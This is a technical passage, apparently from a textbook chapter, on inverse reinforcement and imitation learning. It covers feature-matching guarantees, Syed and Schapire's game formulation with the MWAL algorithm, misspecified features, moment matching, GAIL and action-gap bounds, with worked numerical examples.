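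The bound also has to hold for the least favourable w, even if the demonstrations make that w very implausible. Brown and Niekum measured what this costs on 200 random 9-by-9 grids with eight features. They used Bayesian IRL, which gives more weight to rewards that explain the observed actions better. For each of many sampled rewards, they computed how far the learner fell short of the best policy, and they reported an upper bound on the 95th percentile of these losses. After one demonstration this bound averaged 0.94, and it was at least as large as the true loss in 98% of cases. Syed and Schapire's bound after one demonstration was 142.59, although no two policies in these grids can differ by more than 10. Brown and Niekum calculate that it would take 23,146 demonstrations to bring that bound down to 0.94. (With their stated settings, the formula they print gives about 11,800, which hardly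 changes the comparison.)

The Bayesian bound is a different kind of guarantee because it depends on a prior over rewards and on an assumption about how reliably the expert picks good actions. When Brown and Niekum made one in five of the expert's actions random but ran the method on the assumption that the expert was nearly perfect, the bound was often lower than the true loss.

Their driving experiment shows why a feature gap is a poor way to rank policies. The demonstrator avoided collisions and changed lanes at random. Of three candidate policies, the one that avoided collisions but preferred the right lane had the largest feature gap, 5.51. The policy that tried to hit cars had a gap of 4.11, and the one that ignored other cars had a gap of 1.93. Lane features are always active and collisions are rarer, so the lanes dominated the comparison. The Bayesian bound ranked the three correctly.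 A small feature gap guarantees a small loss for rewards in the class, but a policy with a larger gap may still be better.

Later work uses such bounds to decide when to stop collecting data. In *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a robot computes a high-confidence bound on its loss and asks for more demonstrations until the bound is low enough. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lets the learner choose the starting state of each demonstration and bounds the expected number of demonstrations it will need. The real number may be lower, because one trajectory usually passes through several informative states.

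### The original experiments

Abbeel and Ng tested the method on the 128-by-128 grid from the previous section. About one in ten of its 64 regions carried a positive reward. The agent could move in four directions, but 30% of its actions failed and moved it at random. The discount factor was 0.99.

Abbeel and Ng compared their algorithm with three simpler ones. One copied the expert's action in any state that appeared in the demonstrations and acted at random elsewhere. The other two used a single rule for each region, either reproducing the expert's action frequencies there or always taking the expert's most common action. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm came close to the expert's score after a few trajectories, far fewer than the others needed. The two region-based methods beat simple copying at first but never reached the expert's score, because the expert's policy varies within a region. When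 Abbeel and Ng specified in advance which regions had any reward, their algorithm needed still fewer demonstrations. By comparison, the theoretical bound is about 100,000 trajectories with 64 features, an ε of a tenth of the largest possible score, and δ = 0.05.

The test favoured the algorithm in some respects. The true reward lay exactly in the assumed class, and the algorithm could plan with the true transition probabilities, which the copying methods did not use. The reported score also came from the best policy on the final list, which a user who does not know the reward cannot be sure of picking.

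In Abbeel and Ng's second experiment, one of them drove in a highway simulator for two minutes in each of five styles, including a "nasty" style in which the driver tried to hit as many cars as possible. The learner reproduced each style recognisably, but not always closely. For example, the nasty demonstrator spent 47% of the time in the middle lane, and the learner spent 32%. Abbeel and Ng could not report scores because nobody had written down a true reward for any style.

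Current systems work with much richer inputs. In *Non-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Successor Feature Matching*, Jain, Wiltzer and colleagues (2024) train neural networks on ten simulated control tasks, using one demonstration per task and without seeing the expert's actions. As in the projection algorithm, the reward at each stage comes from the difference between the expert's and the learner's feature expectations, but here the features are learned. The method's average normalised return was 16% higher than that of the competing methods tested.

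### When the features leave something out

All these guarantees assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of the features. Suppose a delivery robot starts in a quiet aisle and can stay or switch to a busy one, or back, at every step. The only feature is "carrying a load", which is 1 in both aisles. The true reward is 1 in the quiet aisle and 0 in the busy one, where the robot gets in people's way. The expert stays in the quiet aisle, while the learner moves to the busy aisle after the first step and stays there. The learner matches the expert's feature totals but earns less true reward.

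With γ = 0.9, the expert and the learner both have a feature total of 10, so they score the same under every w. Under the true reward, the expert scores 10 and the learner scores 1. More demonstrations would not help, because the features already match exactly. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm would stop at the arbitrary policy it starts with, since every policy has the same feature total.

Abbeel and Ng show that if the true reward differs from some weighted sum of the features by at most ε_R in every state, the learner's additional loss is at most proportional to ε_R, which they call "graceful degradation". Syed and Schapire give the explicit bound, 2ε_R/(1−γ). The part of the reward that the features miss can add or subtract at most ε_R per step, so its discounted total is within ε_R/(1−γ) of zero for any policy, and the totals for two policies differ by at most twice that. For the robot, the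 closest weighted sum of the features is 0.5 in both aisles, which gives ε_R = 0.5 and a bound of 10. The actual gap is 9. Even a small omission matters when the horizon is long. With ε_R = 0.05, the extra loss can reach 1 at γ = 0.9 and 10 at γ = 0.99.

In the literature, "misspecified" sometimes refers to a different problem. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025), for example, allows for an expert whose policy the learner cannot represent, but still assumes that the true reward is in the reward class.

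Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018), in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, bound the score gap by the sum of a term that better matching can remove and one that it cannot. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of features the expert knows, with a weight vector of Euclidean length 1, and that the learner sees only some of these features or some combinations of them. Their "teaching risk" is the length of the part of the weight vector in directions the learner cannot see. The score gap is at most a multiple of the mismatch the learner can see, plus the teaching risk times the largest distance between any two policies' true feature expectations.

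In the robot example, the true features are the time in each aisle, and the true weights are 1 and 0. The learner sees only the total time, so it cannot tell how that time is split between the aisles. The teaching risk is 1/√2, or about 0.71. The expert's aisle times are 10 and 0 and the learner's are 1 and 9, so they are about 12.7 apart. Multiplying this distance by the teaching risk gives the score gap of 9.

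A better expert does not necessarily help the learner. Haug and colleagues describe a row of five cells with rewards that rise from −1 on the left to 1 on the right, and a learner that sees only whether it is in the middle cell. The best policy goes right and alternates between the last two cells, but to this learner it looks identical to a policy that goes left and alternates between the two worst cells. A demonstrator who stays around the middle gives the learner a better worst case. Haug and colleagues propose that the expert teach the learner new features, starting with those that reduce the teaching risk most. This requires an expert who can say which features matter.

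Jain and colleagues try to avoid the problem by learning features that distinguish many kinds of behaviour. They acknowledge that, without privileged information, nobody can generally ensure that such features contain the expert's reward. Their good scores support the approach on tasks whose rewards they could check. In a new task, an engineer can at least compare the expert and the learner on quantities that were not in the feature list, such as time spent in the busy aisle. A difference gives the engineer something specific to ask the expert about, though it does not prove that the learner is worse.

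## Setting up the problem as a game between a policy and a reward

A learner that matches the expert's feature totals scores about as well as the expert, and therefore also about as badly. Syed and Schapire remove this ceiling by turning the problem into a game between two players. The policy player chooses the learner's policy π. The reward player chooses a reward r from the reward class and tries to make the learner look as bad as possible beside the expert. The policy player receives

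J(π; r) − J(π_E; r),

which is the learner's score minus the expert's, and the reward player loses the same amount, so the game is zero-sum. In reality nobody picks the reward to spite the learner. The opponent stands in for the user's ignorance. A learner that beats the expert by some margin under the worst reward in the class beats it by at least that margin under the true reward, provided the class contains it.

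Syed and Schapire let the reward be a weighted sum of k known features, with weights that are non-negative and add up to 1. A user therefore has to know that each feature is good, but not how good. Write μ(ψ) for the feature expectations of a mixed policy ψ, and μ_E for the expert's. The value of the game is

v* = max over ψ of min over w of [w·μ(ψ) − w·μ_E].

This is the largest lead over the expert that a learner can secure without knowing the weights.

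### A courier with three routes

Suppose a courier picks one of three routes each morning. Route A delivers 4 parcels and 1 letter, route B delivers 1 parcel and 4 letters, and route C delivers nothing. An expert courier averages 2 parcels and 2 letters. Both kinds of delivery are good, but the learner doesn't know how much a parcel is worth compared with a letter.

| Strategy | Parcels | Letters | Smallest lead over the expert |
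|---|---|---|---|
| Route A | 4 | 1 | −1 |
| Route B | 1 | 4 | −1 |
| Route C | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| A and B, half the time each | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| A 40%, B 40%, C 20% | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The last column shows the policy player's payoff, because the reward player does best by putting all the weight on the feature where the learner's lead is smallest. The equal mix of A and B leads by 0.5 on both features, so it beats the expert by 0.5 under every permitted weighting. No strategy can guarantee more, because the reward player can value parcels and letters equally. Routes A and B then both score 2.5, route C scores 0 and the expert scores 2, so no mix of routes leads by more than 0.5. Therefore v* = 0.5.

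To match the expert's totals exactly, a learner must use the strategy in the last row, the only mix that averages 2 parcels and 2 letters. This strategy wastes one day in five on route C.

The expert's behaviour still affects which strategy the learner chooses in the game. If the expert averaged 3 parcels and 1 letter, the best strategy would be to take route A five days out of six. This averages 3.5 parcels and 1.5 letters, again 0.5 more than the expert on both. Syed and Schapire also cover the case with no expert, by setting μ_E to zero. The learner then maximises its worst-case score, so the courier would use the equal mix, which guarantees 2.5. If only parcels counted, that mix would score 0.5 less than the expert who prefers parcels.

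### Why the value is never negative

In the formula for v*, the policy player commits first and the reward player replies. Von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that v* would be the same if the reward player went first, because the payoff is linear in each player's choice and each player can average its options. In that order, the policy player can answer any reward with a policy that is optimal for it, which scores at least as well as the expert. So v* is at least 0.

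Syed and colleagues give a shorter argument that applies when the learner may use any stationary policy. The learner could copy the expert and get exactly 0, so its best result is at least 0. They describe a positive v* as "a kind of insurance against bad experts".

### The multiplicative-weights algorithm

For the courier, the whole game fits in a table with two rows and three columns. In a realistic problem the table has one column for each deterministic policy, and their number grows exponentially with the number of states. Syed and Schapire therefore use a method by Freund and Schapire that never writes the table down. They call their version MWAL, for multiplicative weights for apprenticeship learning. It works as follows:

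1. Estimate the expert's feature expectations from the demonstrations, and choose a number of rounds N.
2. Set β = 1/(1 + √(2 ln k / N)), which is slightly below 1 when N is large.
3. For a policy with feature expectations μ, define the rescaled lead on feature i as G(i) = [(1 − γ)(μ(i) − μ_E(i)) + 2]/4. If all features lie between −1 and 1, G(i) lies between 0 and 1.
4. Give every feature a raw weight of 1.
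5. Divide the raw weights by their sum to get w.
6. Compute an optimal policy for the reward w·φ.
7. Compute the feature expectations of that policy.
8. Multiply each feature's raw weight by β^G(i), and return to step 5 until N rounds are complete.
9. Return the mixed policy that picks each of the N policies with probability 1/N.

In step 8, the reward player updates the feature weights. A feature's weight shrinks more when the learner is further ahead of the expert on it, so weight shifts towards the features on which the learner is doing badly.

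In the courier example with γ = 0.8 and N = 100, β ≈ 0.895. The weights are equal in round 1, so routes A and B tie. If the algorithm picks A, A's rescaled leads are 0.6 on parcels and 0.45 on letters, and the update gives parcels 49.6% of the weight and letters 50.4%. This makes B the better route in round 2, and B's update makes the weights equal again. The algorithm alternates between A and B for 100 rounds, never tries C, and returns the equal mix. Returning only the last route, B, would be a poor answer because B delivers only one parcel.

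The average works because the weight updates let the reward player do nearly as well over the N rounds as it would have done with the best single w chosen in hindsight. Its average shortfall, called regret, shrinks in proportion to √(ln k / N). In each round the policy player replies optimally to the current w, so its lead is at least v*. Averaged over the rounds, its lead under any fixed w is therefore at least v* minus the regret. The mixed policy has this same average lead because scores are linear in feature expectations.

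### What the theorem guarantees

Syed and Schapire's Theorem 2 makes this exact. With probability at least 1 − δ, the mixed policy satisfies

score of the learner ≥ score of the expert + v* − ε

if the number of demonstrations meets the bound given in the previous section and

N ≥ 9 ln k / (2(ε′(1 − γ))²), where ε′ = [ε − (2ε_F + ε_P + 2ε_H + 2ε_R/(1 − γ))]/3.

The four terms subtracted from ε account for errors in the computed feature expectations (ε_F), imperfect planning in step 6 (ε_P), truncated demonstrations (ε_H) and the part of the true reward that the features don't capture (ε_R).

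If all four are zero, ten features with γ = 0.9 and ε = 1 require about 9,300 rounds, and 100 features require about 18,700. The bound for the projection algorithm grows slightly faster than k itself. (The 6,900 iterations given earlier for that algorithm left no room for error in the expert's totals. Reserving half of ε for that error raises the figure to about 33,000.)

Small imperfections quickly use up the error budget. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, an ε_R of 0.04 takes up 80% of the budget, and the required numbers of rounds and demonstrations each rise 25-fold. An ε_R of 0.05 uses the whole budget, so the theorem gives no guarantee for ε = 1.

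Syed and Schapire note that at least one of the N policies must satisfy the guarantee by itself, but which one depends on the true weights. For the courier, it is policy A if parcels matter more and policy B if letters do. A user who wants one stationary policy that is safe under all weightings can convert the mixture through its occupancy measure, or use Syed and colleagues' linear program. The program's unknowns are the entries of an occupancy measure and a margin. It maximises the margin, subject to the Bellman flow constraint and to the learner leading the expert by at least that margin on every feature. In their experiments, solving the program was up to a hundred times faster than running MWAL.

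### The driving experiment

Syed and Schapire compared MWAL with the projection algorithm in a small simulator of a three-lane highway. The three features rewarded speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. One expert drove at top speed and was indifferent to collisions. Another drove slowly and tried to hit cars and leave the road.

| Demonstrations | Driver | Speed | Collisions per second | Off-road per second |
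|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast expert | Expert | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| | Projection | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| | MWAL | Fast | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bad expert | Expert | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| | Projection | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| | MWAL | Medium | 0 | 0 |
| None | MWAL | Medium | 0 | 0 |

The projection algorithm reproduced both experts' faults. MWAL ignored the bad expert almost entirely, because a learner could beat that expert on every feature at once.

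The fast expert is harder to beat because it already drives at top speed. The learner's lead on speed is therefore at most 0, and so is v*. The theorem then guarantees only that the learner does about as well as the expert. MWAL still halved the collisions, but a top-speed learner that collided 1.1 times a second would also have met the guarantee. A slower, safer learner would not have met it, because it would do worse than the expert under a reward that counted only speed. A user who knows that collisions matter more than speed has to build that into the reward class, for instance by setting a minimum weight for collisions.

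### From one-sided to two-sided guarantees

MWAL's advantage depends on knowing whether each feature raises or lowers the reward. If letters lowered the reward and nothing else counted, the equal mix of routes A and B would score −2.5 and the expert −2. The user can guard against this by adding the negative of every feature, but then v* falls to 0, and the courier's only optimal strategy is to match the expert exactly with a mix that includes route C.

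The projection algorithm solves a version of the same game. Ho and Ermon show this by letting the reward player choose any weights, positive or negative, whose Euclidean length is at most 1. The reward player's best reply then points along the difference between the expert's and the policy's feature expectations. The policy player's loss equals the distance between them, so minimising it is feature matching. The two methods therefore differ in which set of weights the reward player may choose from, and the right set depends on what is known about the reward.

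### Three kinds of moment

Swamy and colleagues apply the game to imitation in general. Their reward classes are closed under negation, so the guarantee is two-sided. They consider episodes of T steps without discounting, with rewards between −1 and 1. A moment here is the expected value of some function of states and actions, and the learner tries to match the expert's moments for every function f in a class. Swamy and colleagues distinguish three kinds:

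- **Reward moments.** The learner acts in the environment, and f is added up along its trajectories and along the expert's. This requires the environment or a good simulator.
- **Off-policy Q moments.** At each state in the demonstrations, f compares the learner's action with the one the expert took. This needs only the recordings, and behavioural cloning is an example.
- **On-policy Q moments.** At each state that the learner reaches, f compares its action with what the expert would have done. This requires an expert who can answer questions during training. DAgger, a method that repeatedly collects such answers and retrains the learner on them, is an example.

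For the two Q kinds, f is a Q function, which gives the total reward that follows from an action. These comparisons rest on the performance difference lemma, which states that the gap between two policies' scores equals a sum over the states one of them visits. Each term is the difference in Q value between the two policies' actions in that state.

If the learner can represent the expert's policy, all three games have a value of 0. Copying the expert gives 0 against every f, and a policy that scores higher than the expert under f scores lower than the expert under −f.

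Training never reaches this equilibrium exactly, so Swamy and colleagues assume an approximate one, in which neither player can improve its average payoff per step by more than ε/2. Switching to the worst f in the class would then raise the learner's mismatch by at most ε/2 per step. The current mismatch is itself at most ε/2 per step, because the learner could reduce it to 0 by copying the expert. The mismatch is therefore at most ε per step for every f in the class.

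| What the learner matches | What it needs | Worst-case imitation gap |
|---|---|---|
| Reward moments | Demonstrations and the environment | O(εT) |
| Off-policy Q moments | Demonstrations only | O(εT²) |
| On-policy Q moments | The environment and an expert to question | O(εHT) |

For reward moments, a mismatch of ε per step over T steps gives a gap proportional to εT. A Q function can be as large as T, so Swamy and colleagues divide it by 2T to put it on the same scale as the other functions. An error of ε on that scale is up to 2εT in actual Q values, so over T steps the gap is proportional to εT². These bounds hold for any algorithm that finds such an approximate equilibrium, and they do not depend on the number of states. They assume that nothing else in the environment reacts to the learner, because Bergerault and colleagues point out that individual scores are not a sufficient guarantee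 with several strategic agents.

### CLIFF, LOOP and the meaning of H

In the CLIFF problem, one bad action sends the learner over an edge into a state it can never leave. The learner receives a reward of −1 for that action and for every later step. The expert never falls. Let T = 100 and ε = 0.001, and suppose the learner can fall only on the first step.

If the learner matches reward moments to within ε, the mismatch includes a fall and everything after it. A fall reduces the total reward by 100, or by 1 per step on average over T = 100 steps, so with ε = 0.001 the learner can fall in at most one episode in 1,000. Its expected loss is therefore at most 0.1, which is εT.

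A learner that matches off-policy Q moments is judged only on states from the expert's recordings, which include no falls. If it takes the bad action 10% of the time on the first step and makes no errors on the other 99, its average error is also 0.001. But when it acts for itself, its expected loss is 0.1 × 100 = 10, which equals εT² with ε = 0.001 and T = 100.

The constant H measures how bad a single mistake can be if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. It is an upper bound on the difference between f(s, a) and the average of f(s, a′) over the expert's own actions a′, for every state, every action and every Q function f in the class. In LOOP, the expert tries to stay in one particular state and heads straight back if it leaves, so a mistake sets it back about one step and H is 1. In CLIFF, the expert cannot climb back up, and H is about T. With the numbers above, the on-policy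 bound is of order 0.1 for LOOP and 10 for CLIFF. Questioning the expert therefore helps most when the expert can show the learner how to recover. H also depends on the class of rewards, because a fall does not increase H if no reward in the class penalises it.

The value of ε can be much larger than the learner's error rate. Suppose the learner in CLIFF has a 0.1% chance of taking the bad action at every step, not just the first. It then spends an average of about 4.9 of its 100 steps falling or fallen, so its reward mismatch is 0.049 per step, almost fifty times its error rate. Swamy and colleagues prove that in such problems an error rate of κ can leave the learner's total reward below the expert's by an amount proportional to κT², whatever kind of feedback the learner receives. Reaching a small ε may therefore require an error rate that shrinks as episodes get longer.

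Reward matching can also be much harder to compute. Suppose there are two actions at each of 20 steps, and every sequence of actions leads to a different state. The learner then has to find the expert's trajectory among more than a million. If it can use the expert's states as a guide, it only has to make 20 separate choices between two actions.

### How the players reach an equilibrium

*A unifying, game-theoretic framework for imitation learning* (Swamy, 2021) describes the general recipe for reaching an approximate equilibrium within a polynomial number of rounds. One player learns slowly from the whole history, so that its regret per round goes to zero, while the other plays its best response to the latest move. MWAL follows this recipe with the reward player as the slow learner.

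When the policy player makes the fast replies, its policies can keep changing abruptly, as the courier's routes did. Swamy and colleagues recommend adding an entropy bonus to the policy player's payoff, which lets them return a single policy instead of averaging many.

### When the expert's totals are noisy

The bounds above treat the expert's moments as known. With few demonstrations, matching the estimated moments too closely can teach the learner the wrong action. Swamy, Rajaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Minimax Optimal Online Imitation Learning via Replay Estimation*, show this with a two-state, two-action problem. The expert always takes the same action, which leads to either state with equal probability. From the second step on, the state never changes, and only the first state gives a reward, which is 1 per step.

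Suppose that, by chance, 55 of 100 demonstrations reach the second state. Behavioural cloning copies the expert's action and gets everything right. A moment-matching learner can match the recorded frequencies at every later step by sometimes choosing the other action at the start. If it matches them fully, it reaches the good state 45% of the time instead of 50% and loses 0.05 on each remaining step.

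Cloning, by contrast, has nothing to copy in a state that the demonstrations missed, while a moment-matching learner can work out which action leads back to familiar states. For n demonstrations, |S| states and T steps, Swamy, Rajaraman and colleagues give worst-case gaps of order |S|T²/n for cloning and T√(|S|/n) for moment matching. Ignoring constants, cloning has the smaller bound once n exceeds |S|T², which is 100,000 demonstrations for ten states and 100 steps.

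Replay estimation runs the cloned policy many times in a simulator. It uses these runs wherever the expert's action is well known and the raw recordings elsewhere. The extra runs average out chance variation in the original recordings, and the learner then matches the smoother totals. In the tabular setting, this reduces the dependence on T and n to the smaller of T^1.5/n and T/√n.

### Adversarial imitation

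In 2016, Ho and Ermon applied the game to large neural networks with generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL). Ho and others had already trained neural-network policies against linear reward classes, in environments with hundreds of observation dimensions. GAIL replaces the linear class with a second network, the discriminator, which learns to distinguish the expert's state–action pairs from the policy's. The policy receives more reward for pairs that the discriminator classifies as the expert's.

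Ho and Ermon derived generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) from a general result about inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Suppose a learner must match the expert's occupancy in every state–action pair while keeping its policy as random as possible. The standard method gives each constraint a multiplier and adjusts the multipliers until all the constraints hold. Here, each multiplier is the negative of the reward that an IRL method would recover for that state–action pair. GAIL relaxes the constraints and uses its discriminator to measure the remaining mismatch by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero only when the two distributions are equal.

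GAIL is now mainly of historical interest. AdRIL, Swamy and colleagues' method for reward moments, outperformed GAIL in every simulated control task they tested. Much of the later theory concerns how hard it is to find the equilibrium. In *Imitation Learning in Discounted Linear MDP without exploration assumptions*, Viano, Skoulakis and Cevher (2024) let the learner discover the transition probabilities by acting, and they bound the total imitation gap by the sum of the two players' regrets. For episodes of T steps in problems that are linear in d features, their method needs on the order of dT²/ε² demonstrations and d³T⁴/ε² practice episodes, up to logarithms.

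A similar split is useful for diagnosing a run that has gone wrong. *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2026) writes the imitation gap in any round as

gap under the true reward = [gap under the true reward − gap under the current learned reward] + gap under the current learned reward.

The expression in brackets is the reward player's error, and the last term is the policy player's error. An engineer can measure only the last term. When a learner scores the same as the expert under the current learned reward, the last term is zero, but the expression in brackets may still be large. The method in that paper trains both players in advance.

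*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that, with unlimited data, solving the entropy-regularised game is equivalent to choosing the reward whose entropy-regularised policy makes the expert's actions most likely. With finite data, the two are still equivalent if transitions are deterministic, but they differ if transitions are random, because the recorded transitions are subject to chance. For linear reward classes, the paper also proves that the divergence between the expert's and the learner's trajectories, beyond the divergence that remains under the best reward in the class, shrinks in proportion to 1/n. *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (2026) regularises both players and covers much more general reward classes. The amount of practice its planning step needs grows in proportion to 1/ε for a fixed strength of regularisation.

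The game need not be zero-sum. In *A Ranking Game for Imitation Learning* (Sikchi, Saran and colleagues, 2022), the reward player fits a reward that is near 0 on the learner's behaviour and near a chosen target on the expert's. It can also use people's rankings of imperfect behaviour, which GAIL cannot. The guarantee is looser than it first appears because errors enter under a square root. With γ = 0.9, a target of 1, rewards between 0 and 1 and a perfectly fitted reward, a policy within 0.01 of the best score under the learned reward may still differ from the expert by up to 1.26 in true score, on a scale of 10.

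### What the reward player's solution means

A finished run leaves the user with a reward as well as a policy, and it is tempting to read that reward as what the expert wants. Consider any convex reward class and a learner that could copy the expert if it chose to. For a given reward r, the policy player can gain

g(r) = max over π of J(π; r) − J(π_E; r).

The gap g(r) is the amount by which the expert falls short of the best score under r. It is never negative, and is zero exactly when the expert is optimal under r. The reward player's optimal strategies are the rewards that minimize g(r), and the minimum is the value of the game. If the value is 0, these strategies are exactly the rewards in the class under which the expert is optimal.

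The worn machine example shows how many there can be. Suppose the class contains every reward that gives x for running a worn machine, y for running a sound one and 0 for repairs, with x and y between −2 and 2. The expert always repairs a worn machine and then runs it.

| x | y | Expert's score | Best score | Policy player's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| 0 | 2 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
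| −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 8 | 10 | 2 |

The true reward is in the first row, but the reward player does equally well with any of the first four. The fourth is zero everywhere and explains the expert only because it makes every policy optimal. Any convex class closed under negation includes the zero reward, because zero is the average of r and −r. Solving the game rules out rewards like the last row's but does not distinguish among the others.

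If the value of the game is positive, no reward in the class makes the expert optimal. The reward player then chooses the reward under which the expert's score is closest to optimal. In the courier example, this reward gives parcels and letters equal weight because that minimizes the learner's lead over the expert. It isn't evidence that the expert values them equally.

Training a new policy on the final reward is therefore risky, because the guarantee covers the policy player's strategy but not necessarily a policy that is optimal for the reward player's strategy. Under the courier's equal weights, route A alone is optimal, yet it scores lower than the expert if only letters count. Under the zero reward, even route C is optimal.

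Entropy regularisation removes part of the problem, because each reward then has only one optimal policy. The zero reward then explains only an expert who chooses actions uniformly at random. Many rewards still lead to the same policy.

GAIL's discriminator is even further from a reward. For two known occupancy measures, the best discriminator rates each state–action pair by the expert's share of the combined visits. If the expert always repairs the worn machine and the learner repairs it with probability 1/4, the discriminator rates running a worn machine 0, repairing it 1/(1 + 0.625) ≈ 0.62, and running a sound one 4/(4 + 2.5) ≈ 0.62. The true rewards for these are 1, 0 and 2. The ratings show what the learner should do more often, and they change whenever the learner does. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) points out that once the learner matches the expert, the rating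 is 1/2 everywhere and carries no information about the reward.

Recovering a reward from such a game requires further assumptions. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) builds the discriminator from two functions, one meant to represent the reward and the other to account for the value of future states. The optimal discriminator yields the true reward up to a constant if that reward depends only on the state, transitions are deterministic, and their structure meets a further condition. Rawat and Rust describe a test on a simulated four-legged robot with two legs disabled. The policy trained with GAIL failed completely, while a robot retrained on the recovered reward learned to crawl.

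## Testing whether a close score means a close policy

A learner that scores as well as the expert under every reward in a class may still take different actions, as the driver on the southern road did. A close score implies close actions in two cases. The first is when the expert takes the best action in every state and every alternative is clearly worse. The second is when the expert follows an entropy-regularised policy and the score includes the bonus for randomness.

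### When one action is clearly best

The argument uses the performance difference lemma, which also underlies the Q-moment bounds and comes from Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*. Define the advantage A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), computed for the expert. It is the change in expected total reward from taking action a once in state s and then following the expert. In these terms, the lemma is

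J(π; r) − J(π_E; r) = Σ μ(s, a) A(s, a),

where μ is the learner's occupancy measure. To see why, let the learner choose the first action and the expert all the later ones. The score changes by the average advantage of that first action. If the learner also chooses the second action, the score changes again, by γ times the average advantage of that action in whatever state the learner has reached. The sum over all steps gives the lemma.

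Now suppose that the expert is deterministic and optimal under r, and that in every state each other action is worse by at least Δ, the action gap. The expert's own action has an advantage of 0 and every other action has an advantage of −Δ or less. Each disagreement at step t therefore costs the learner at least γ^t × Δ. If the learner's score is within ε of the expert's, then

expected discounted number of disagreements ≤ ε/Δ.

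Running the worn machine once instead of repairing it is worth 1 + 0.8 × 8 = 7.4 rather than 8, a loss of 0.6. Repairing a sound machine loses 2, so Δ is the smaller of the two losses, 0.6. The learner that repairs with probability 1/4 scores 6.875 against the expert's 8. The bound on its disagreements is 1.125/0.6 = 1.875, which is exactly how often it runs a worn machine.

Discounted decisions total 1/(1 − γ), so the bound on disagreements is informative only if the score gap ε is below Δ/(1 − γ). For the machine, that limit is 3. A score gap of 0.06 allows at most 0.1 discounted disagreements in 5 discounted decisions, or 2%.

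Even a small score gap can be too large to guarantee that the policies agree. Suppose there is one decision between two actions, with rewards of 1 and 0.99. The expert takes the first and the learner always takes the second, so the learner scores only 0.01 less but never matches the expert's choice. Here ε/Δ = 0.01/0.01 = 1, so the learner disagrees as often as the bound permits. No stronger bound that uses only ε and Δ can hold.

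This argument works with any reward that makes the expert's actions clearly best, even if it isn't the true one. For the machine, a reward of −1 for running it while worn and 2 for running it while sound gives losses of 2.6 and 2, so Δ rises from 0.6 to 2. A learner that scores within 0.06 of the expert under this reward disagrees with the expert at most 0.03 times, instead of 0.1. If a method guarantees a close score under every reward in a class, its user can therefore pick the reward with the largest action gap.

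### Ties, near-ties and imperfect experts

If two actions tie for best, Δ is 0 and the bound gives no information. Syed and Schapire's *A Reduction from Apprenticeship Learning to Classification* describes an expert who has two optimal actions in every state and chooses between them by tossing a coin. A deterministic learner must disagree with this expert at least half the time, but it can still be optimal.

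*Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2024) handles ties by working with the set of optimal actions in each state. The same reasoning then limits how often the learner leaves that set, but it does not restrict which action the learner chooses within it. With continuous actions, no positive Δ exists, because a steering angle a hundredth of a degree from the best one scores almost as well. A user therefore has to measure how far apart the actions are instead of counting disagreements.

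The bound also fails for a suboptimal expert, because some of the learner's departures from the expert's choices then raise the score. In the earlier example with rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1, the two actions that the expert avoids have advantages of −0.5 and +0.5, which cancel for the coin-tossing learner.

If the expert is nearly optimal, falling short of the best score by e, the learner falls short by at most e + ε. The learner therefore departs from the optimal policy at most (e + ε)/Δ times, and the expert at most e/Δ times. With e and ε both 0.06 and Δ = 0.6, those limits are 0.2 and 0.1.

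These counts refer to states on the learner's path. A forecaster cares about the expert's path, where the bound is weaker. The two agents follow the same path until their first disagreement. After that, the expert may pass through states that the learner never enters, and the learner's policy could be wrong in all of them. The bound on the expert's path is therefore ε/(Δ(1 − γ)).

With γ = 0.9, a learner might lose Δ by turning off at the first junction, then drive exactly as the expert would on the new road. It disagrees with the expert once along its own path, but up to 10 times along the expert's path.

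### When the expert's choices are random

Counting disagreements makes little sense for an entropy-regularised expert, because even an exact copy would sometimes choose differently. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares whole sets of action probabilities:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(a) log[p(a)/q(a)].

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from p to q is the average, over actions drawn from p, of the logarithm of the ratio of the action's probability under p to its probability under q. It is 0 only if p and q are equal, and infinite if p sometimes takes an action that q never takes. Swapping p and q can change its value.

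Write J_λ for the score that includes λ times the entropy of the policy at every step, and d(s) for the learner's expected discounted visits to state s. Then

J_λ(π_E; r) − J_λ(π; r) = λ Σ d(s) KL(π(·|s)‖π_E(·|s)).

The derivation starts from the expert's policy, for which λ log π_E(a|s) = Q(s, a) − V(s). Since Q(s, a) is the reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state, each step on the learner's path satisfies, on average,

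λ log π_E(a_t|s_t) = r_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t).

In the discounted sum over all steps, every V cancels except the starting state's, whose average is the expert's regularised score. The learner's plain score therefore equals the expert's regularised score plus λ times the discounted sum of log π_E(a_t|s_t). The learner's entropy bonus averages −λ log π(a_t|s_t) per step, and adding it turns each term into a KL divergence.

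*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* credits the identity to *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020). *Convergence of a model-free entropy-regularized inverse reinforcement learning algorithm* (2024) states it for every reward in a class. Published versions usually use normalised visits, so they divide by 1 − γ.

When the two actions have rewards of 1 and 0.99 and λ = 1, the expert takes the first action 50.25% of the time. The table compares four learners with this expert.

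| Learner | Plain score minus the expert's | Regularised score minus the expert's |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 0 | 0 |
| Fair coin | −0.00002 | −0.00001 |
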